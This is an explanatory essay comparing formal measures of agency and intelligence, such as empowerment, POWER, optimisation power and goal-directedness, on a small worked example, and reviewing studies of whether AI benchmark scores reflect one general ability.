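| Reward earned | A policy | Go to B: 1. Choose at random: 0.32. Go to A: 0.3. Go to D: 0. |
| Optimisation power | A result, given the agent's preferences | Wants B or D most and gets it: 2.58 bits. Wants A most and gets it: 1. Prefers B but gets A: 0.58. |
| Goal-directedness (MEG) | A policy, given a utility function | Wants B or D most and always reaches it: 2.58 bits. Wants A most and always reaches it: 1. Prefers B but always goes to A: almost 0. Chooses at random: 0. |
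| Empowerment, one step | A position | hub: 1.58 bits. start: 1. A: 0. |
| Empowerment, two steps | A position | start: 2 bits. hub: 1.58. A: 0. |
| POWER, γ close to 0 | A position | hub: 0.75. start: 0.67. A: 0.50. |
| POWER, γ close to 1 | A position | start: 0.80. hub: 0.75. A: 0.50. |

### Why some of the numbers match

An agent that wants B and always reaches it scores 2.58 bits on both optimisation power and goal-directedness. The scores match because each action has only one possible result and only one path leads to each outcome, so the chance of reaching B at random depends only on the number of options at each choice.

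If actions can fail, the two measures give different scores. Suppose a move from hub reaches its intended destination 80% of the time and otherwise ends in one of the other two. An agent that always tries for B still scores 2.58 bits of goal-directedness, because we can predict both of its choices perfectly. Its optimisation power is 2.58 bits when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, for an average of 2.07 bits.

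Optimisation power can also equal empowerment. If the default treats every reachable outcome as equally likely, getting the best of four outcomes represents 2 bits of optimisation power, which is also the two-step empowerment of the start state. In a deterministic world, empowerment is therefore the most optimisation power an agent could exercise from its position, measured against that default.

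Empowerment and POWER both rank hub above start for short horizons and start above hub for long ones, but they switch at different points. Empowerment already ranks start higher at two steps, while POWER doesn't until the effective horizon is about four steps. This is because POWER counts the reward at each state along the way, not only where the agent ends up, as empowerment does. An agent on its way to B has to spend a step at hub even if the reward there is poor.

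If an agent can undo its moves, the differences in POWER between positions shrink as the agent becomes more patient. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1−γ, which is 0.01 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Similarly, every square in Klyubin and colleagues' maze has the same empowerment once the horizon is long enough. For a patient agent, both measures change mostly when it makes a move it can't undo, such as leaving the start state.

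### From empowerment to reward

Myers and colleagues proved in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward if rewards are spread evenly over states. Song and colleagues rely on this result. Myers and colleagues were designing an assistant that maximises a person's effective empowerment, so that it can help without knowing what the person wants.

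The proof has two main steps. First, when the horizon is very long, we can't learn more about the distant future from a person's action than we learn about their goal, because the goal shapes everything they go on to do. Second, the action can reveal the goal only if some options are worth much more to the person than others. Myers and colleagues assume that people choose better actions more often, so someone whose options were all about equally good would choose almost at random and reveal little. So if a person's actions carry a lot of information about the future, their choices must make a large difference to their reward.

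The four-outcome world doesn't meet the theorem's other main condition, that a person can eventually reach every state, because nobody can leave A. The first step of the proof also shows a limit to what effective empowerment means at long horizons, since a single action may have almost no effect on the distant future and still be informative about it because it is a sign of what the person wants.

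Myers and colleagues tested their assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook as the person. In three kitchens the pair scored 72, 8.4 and 91 points, compared with 59, 6.0 and 69 when the assistant moved at random. An older method estimates the cook's available control by measuring how widely random actions scatter the final state. An assistant using that method scored lower than the random one in all three kitchens. In these tests, exercised control was a better guide to reward than available control, though the older method is known to work poorly in complicated environments.

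Even with a good assistant, people's empowerment can conflict with their goals. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices about where to go on holiday. An assistant that discouraged them from having the child would preserve their options but work against their goal.

### From POWER to universal intelligence

Universal intelligence averages one agent's success over many environments, each made up of a world and a way of earning reward. If we keep the world fixed and vary only the rewards, we get something close to POWER. The main remaining difference is that POWER scores a position, because it assumes the best possible policy for each goal. It would score an agent if we used that agent's actual policy instead.

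We can calculate this hybrid score in the four-outcome world. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent knows all the rewards, and γ is close to 1. The fixed rule that always goes to B averages 0.50, the same as acting at random. An agent that looks one step ahead goes to whichever of A and hub has the higher reward, and from hub it picks the best of B, C and D. It averages 0.71. An agent that looks two steps ahead averages 0.80, the highest possible score. Varying the goals distinguishes the fixed rule from the two-step agent, which both reached B when there was a single goal.

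This is a resemblance rather than a theorem. Universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight, whereas POWER requires someone to choose the distribution of goals. An agent in Legg and Hutter's setting also has to learn what earns reward as it acts, while the agents in this calculation know from the start.

### Six cases that separate the definitions

Most familiar examples of intelligence are good at everything these definitions mention. The systems below are good at only some of it.

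| System | Intelligent according to | An agent according to |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None of them | Goal-directedness in bits, and Levin in a primitive form |
| Lottery winner, judged only by the win | None of them | None of them |
| Brilliant predictor that never acts | Bostrom, if it can also plan | None of them, unless we suppose it wants nothing to change |
| Capable but impatient agent | Bostrom, and universal intelligence with some loss | Goal-directedness, and Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test |
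| Patient but inept agent | None of them | Cohen and co-authors, Levin, and the adaptation test |
| Natural selection | None of them, though Yudkowsky credits it with great optimisation power | Arguably the adaptation test |

A thermostat can score highly for goal-directedness. But it follows only one rule, so it gets almost no reward in most of the environments that universal intelligence covers, and the thermostat on its own fails the adaptation test.

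Suppose someone picks lottery numbers at random and wins at odds of one in 16.8 million. The win scores 24 bits of optimisation power, more than nine times the score for reaching B. If we average over all the possible outcomes, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest, the score is practically 0. Goal-directedness is also 0, because assuming they wanted to win doesn't help us predict which numbers they picked. The prize doesn't make the winner more intelligent, but it does give them more control over the future. Their empowerment and POWER increase because a rich person can bring about more outcomes.

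The predictor knows exactly what would follow from any action but always does nothing. Its effective empowerment is 0 because its actions never vary. If doing nothing is the default, it also has no measurable optimisation power, because it has changed nothing. Its ordinary empowerment might still be enormous if it were connected to a power grid, even if it never used the connection. It scores low on universal intelligence, but would score higher if it announced its forecasts, because an announcement is an action and some environments reward correct predictions.

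The impatient and inept agents show most clearly that ability and foresight differ. In the four-outcome world, the impatient agent has γ = 0.2 and goes to A, its first choice. It earns a reward of 0.3 and scores 1 bit for both optimisation power and goal-directedness. The inept agent cares about the distant future and wants B, but confuses B with C. It goes right, carries out its two-step plan, and ends up in C with a reward of 0 and 0 bits of optimisation power.

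An observer who knows that the inept agent wants B would measure its goal-directedness as 1.58 bits in the wrong direction, because it behaves much like an agent trying to avoid B. An observer who doesn't know this would probably conclude that it wants C and measure 2.58 bits. The impatient agent is more intelligent by Bostrom's definition. Levin would rank the inept agent higher because its goals extend further, and only the inept agent is a long-term planning agent in Cohen and co-authors' sense. A law restricting long-term planners would not apply to the impatient agent, but it would apply to the inept one unless that agent fell below the law's capability threshold.

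Natural selection has no foresight, yet over millions of years it has produced eyes and wings. It is too wasteful to count as intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, but it arguably passes the adaptation test, because it responds when its effects change. For example, if soot darkens the trees where moths rest, selection starts to favour darker moths. Altair wouldn't call natural selection an agent, because it has no world model.

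### Do the measures agree about real AI systems?

At least two of the measures agree fairly well on actual AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. According to the online magazine Aigazine, Epoch AI later used the index to predict time horizons with an R² of 0.92, meaning that the index accounted for 92% of the variation between models. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, applies the same idea to Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, using a version of the index that includes Anthropic's own tests.

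A close fit over several years of progress doesn't guarantee the right order for models released at about the same time. Aigazine gives predicted horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2, a ratio of 1.4. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes. If the models in the fit were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between four minutes and five hours, then even with an R² of 0.92, each prediction would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4, which is as large as the predicted gap between the two newer models.

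The two measures are also built in a similar way. Nguyen and Fithian describe both as applications of item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Unlike METR, Epoch AI doesn't convert its result into human time. This lets it combine very different tests, but its scores mean little except in comparison with each other.

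### One general ability or several?

The index works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, so a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark, for example, predicts its rank in another subject nearly as well as its rank on a second mathematics benchmark.

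Psychologists found the same pattern in human intelligence tests more than a century ago and explained it by a general factor, an unobserved ability that contributes to every score. Several studies from 2026 look for such a factor in language models:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variation in scores.
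- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70%, but that up to three were stronger than chance would produce.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor, but the correlation between a test of programming and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. Some of its correlations rest on as few as five models.

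The number of factors depends partly on the rule researchers use to count them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Another study, of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, found eight factors.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the question in two ways on the same data and got different answers. The data covered 96 configurations of leading models (some were the same model with different reasoning settings) on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require software tools. Zhu found only one factor using the standard rule for counting factors, and the four work-related tests didn't form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for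 74.5% of the tests' shared variation.

For the second test, Zhu hid each work-related benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. This improvement was small but larger than expected by chance. It also appeared for most of the other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of an ability specific to paid work. It disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. A single average score therefore explains most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them.

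Much of the agreement may arise because newer models are better at almost everything. Among schoolchildren of different ages, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though they are different traits. Release date plays a similar role for AI models, and it explained about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. If release date explained half the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, their correlation would still be 0.5.

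When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, and that this helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons. Adjusting for release date can also remove real differences in capability, because newer models are more capable.

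All of these studies compare language models, which developers train on similar text with similar methods, and improvements tend to spread from one company to another. A strong general factor in this group doesn't show that the same abilities must go together in every possible agent. Stockfish would beat any of these models at chess but score nothing on a general knowledge test. If the sample also included chess programs, bees and thermostats, the correlations between tests would probably be much lower.

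The benchmarks also all measure success at tasks that someone has set, so their agreement doesn't show whether measures of empowerment, planning horizon or goal-directedness would rank systems in the same order. Those measures can disagree with task success, as they did for o3 and GPT-4o on Song and colleagues' websites.

### Can one equation cover both agency and intelligence?

Three papers from 2026 propose a single framework for agency, intelligence or both. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, start with a quantity they call bi-predictability:

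P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′))

S is the situation in which the agent acts, A is its action and S′ is what it observes next. The top of the fraction is how much S and A together reveal about S′, and the bottom is the variety in S, A and S′ added together. Except in quantum systems, P can't be more than 1/2, because the information that S and A share with S′ can't exceed either the variety in S and A or the variety in S′.

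Hafez and colleagues then set three conditions for agency. The situation must not completely determine the action, the action must affect the result, and predicting results from causes must be harder or easier than working out causes from results. Intelligence requires an agent to learn, to monitor how well its predictions work, and to change what it can sense and do when those predictions fail. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence, because nobody has built them to calculate P for themselves or to redesign their inputs and outputs. This conclusion follows from the definition, so the experiments don't test it.

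In the four-outcome world, these conditions give strange results. A system at hub that always goes to B isn't an agent, because its situation determines its action. If it picks at random among B, C and D, P is 1/2, the highest possible value, but it still isn't an agent, because we can work out the action from the result just as well as the result from the action. If we add a second button at hub that also leads to B, and the system picks at random among the four buttons, it meets every condition, because we can no longer tell from its arrival at B which button it pressed.

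In 600 simulations of a double pendulum, which makes no choices, P averaged between 0.47 and 0.48, higher than the 0.33 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that an AI controls. The experiments mainly support a more practical use of P, detecting when something has disturbed a system. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the robot in eight ways, such as increasing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. Monitoring P and three related quantities detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for monitoring the robot's reward, and usually detected them sooner. In conversations between language models, the same quantities changed whenever someone inserted a contradiction or an irrelevant remark.

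This could make P a useful alarm, although four signals had more chances to detect a disturbance than one. P isn't a scale of intelligence, since the pendulum scores higher than the trained robot. That comparison is itself uncertain, because the researchers had to group continuous measurements into categories before calculating P. They used 16 categories for each of the pendulum's variables and only three for each of the robot's, and reported that even four gave unreliable estimates for the robot. P also compares each situation only with the next one, so it doesn't measure how far ahead a system plans.

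Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a kind of energy efficiency:

χ = W / I

W is the physical work that an agent causes in its environment, beyond what a passive object in its place would have caused. I is the information the agent irreversibly processes, for example by erasing its memory, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The two are physically linked because erasing information always releases some energy, usually as heat. The ratio W/I resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion to divide optimisation power by the resources used, but it uses work instead of improbability.

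Fagan's definition applies equally to brains, computers and cells, but it gives a high score to anything that releases a lot of energy with a simple decision. Suppose a thermostat turns on a two-kilowatt heater for an hour and we count the decision as one bit. The heater uses 7.2 million joules, so the thermostat's intelligence is about 10 million joules per nat. A chess program might process billions of bits to move a piece that weighs a few grams, and its score would be close to zero. Fagan's second version counts only work towards a goal, but it doesn't change the ranking because heating the room is the thermostat's goal.

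As with the earlier measures, someone has to supply the goal, the period of time and the level of detail of the description. Fagan proposes drawing the boundary between agent and environment where it makes the agent's scores highest, so that choice isn't left entirely to the observer. The passive object has the same role as the default in optimisation power. Fagan supports the framework mainly by deriving known equations for quantum measurement from it and exploring a possible connection with gravity. Even if these derivations are right, they don't show that χ would rank a crow above a thermostat.

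Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines agency as a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a term for any other goals a system has. Kapelko argues that the first two cover every commonly listed instrumental goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, but concedes that the definition "rests on rather weak formal grounds". The theory doesn't determine the weights, so if one system is more curious and another is more empowered, we can make either the greater agent by changing them.
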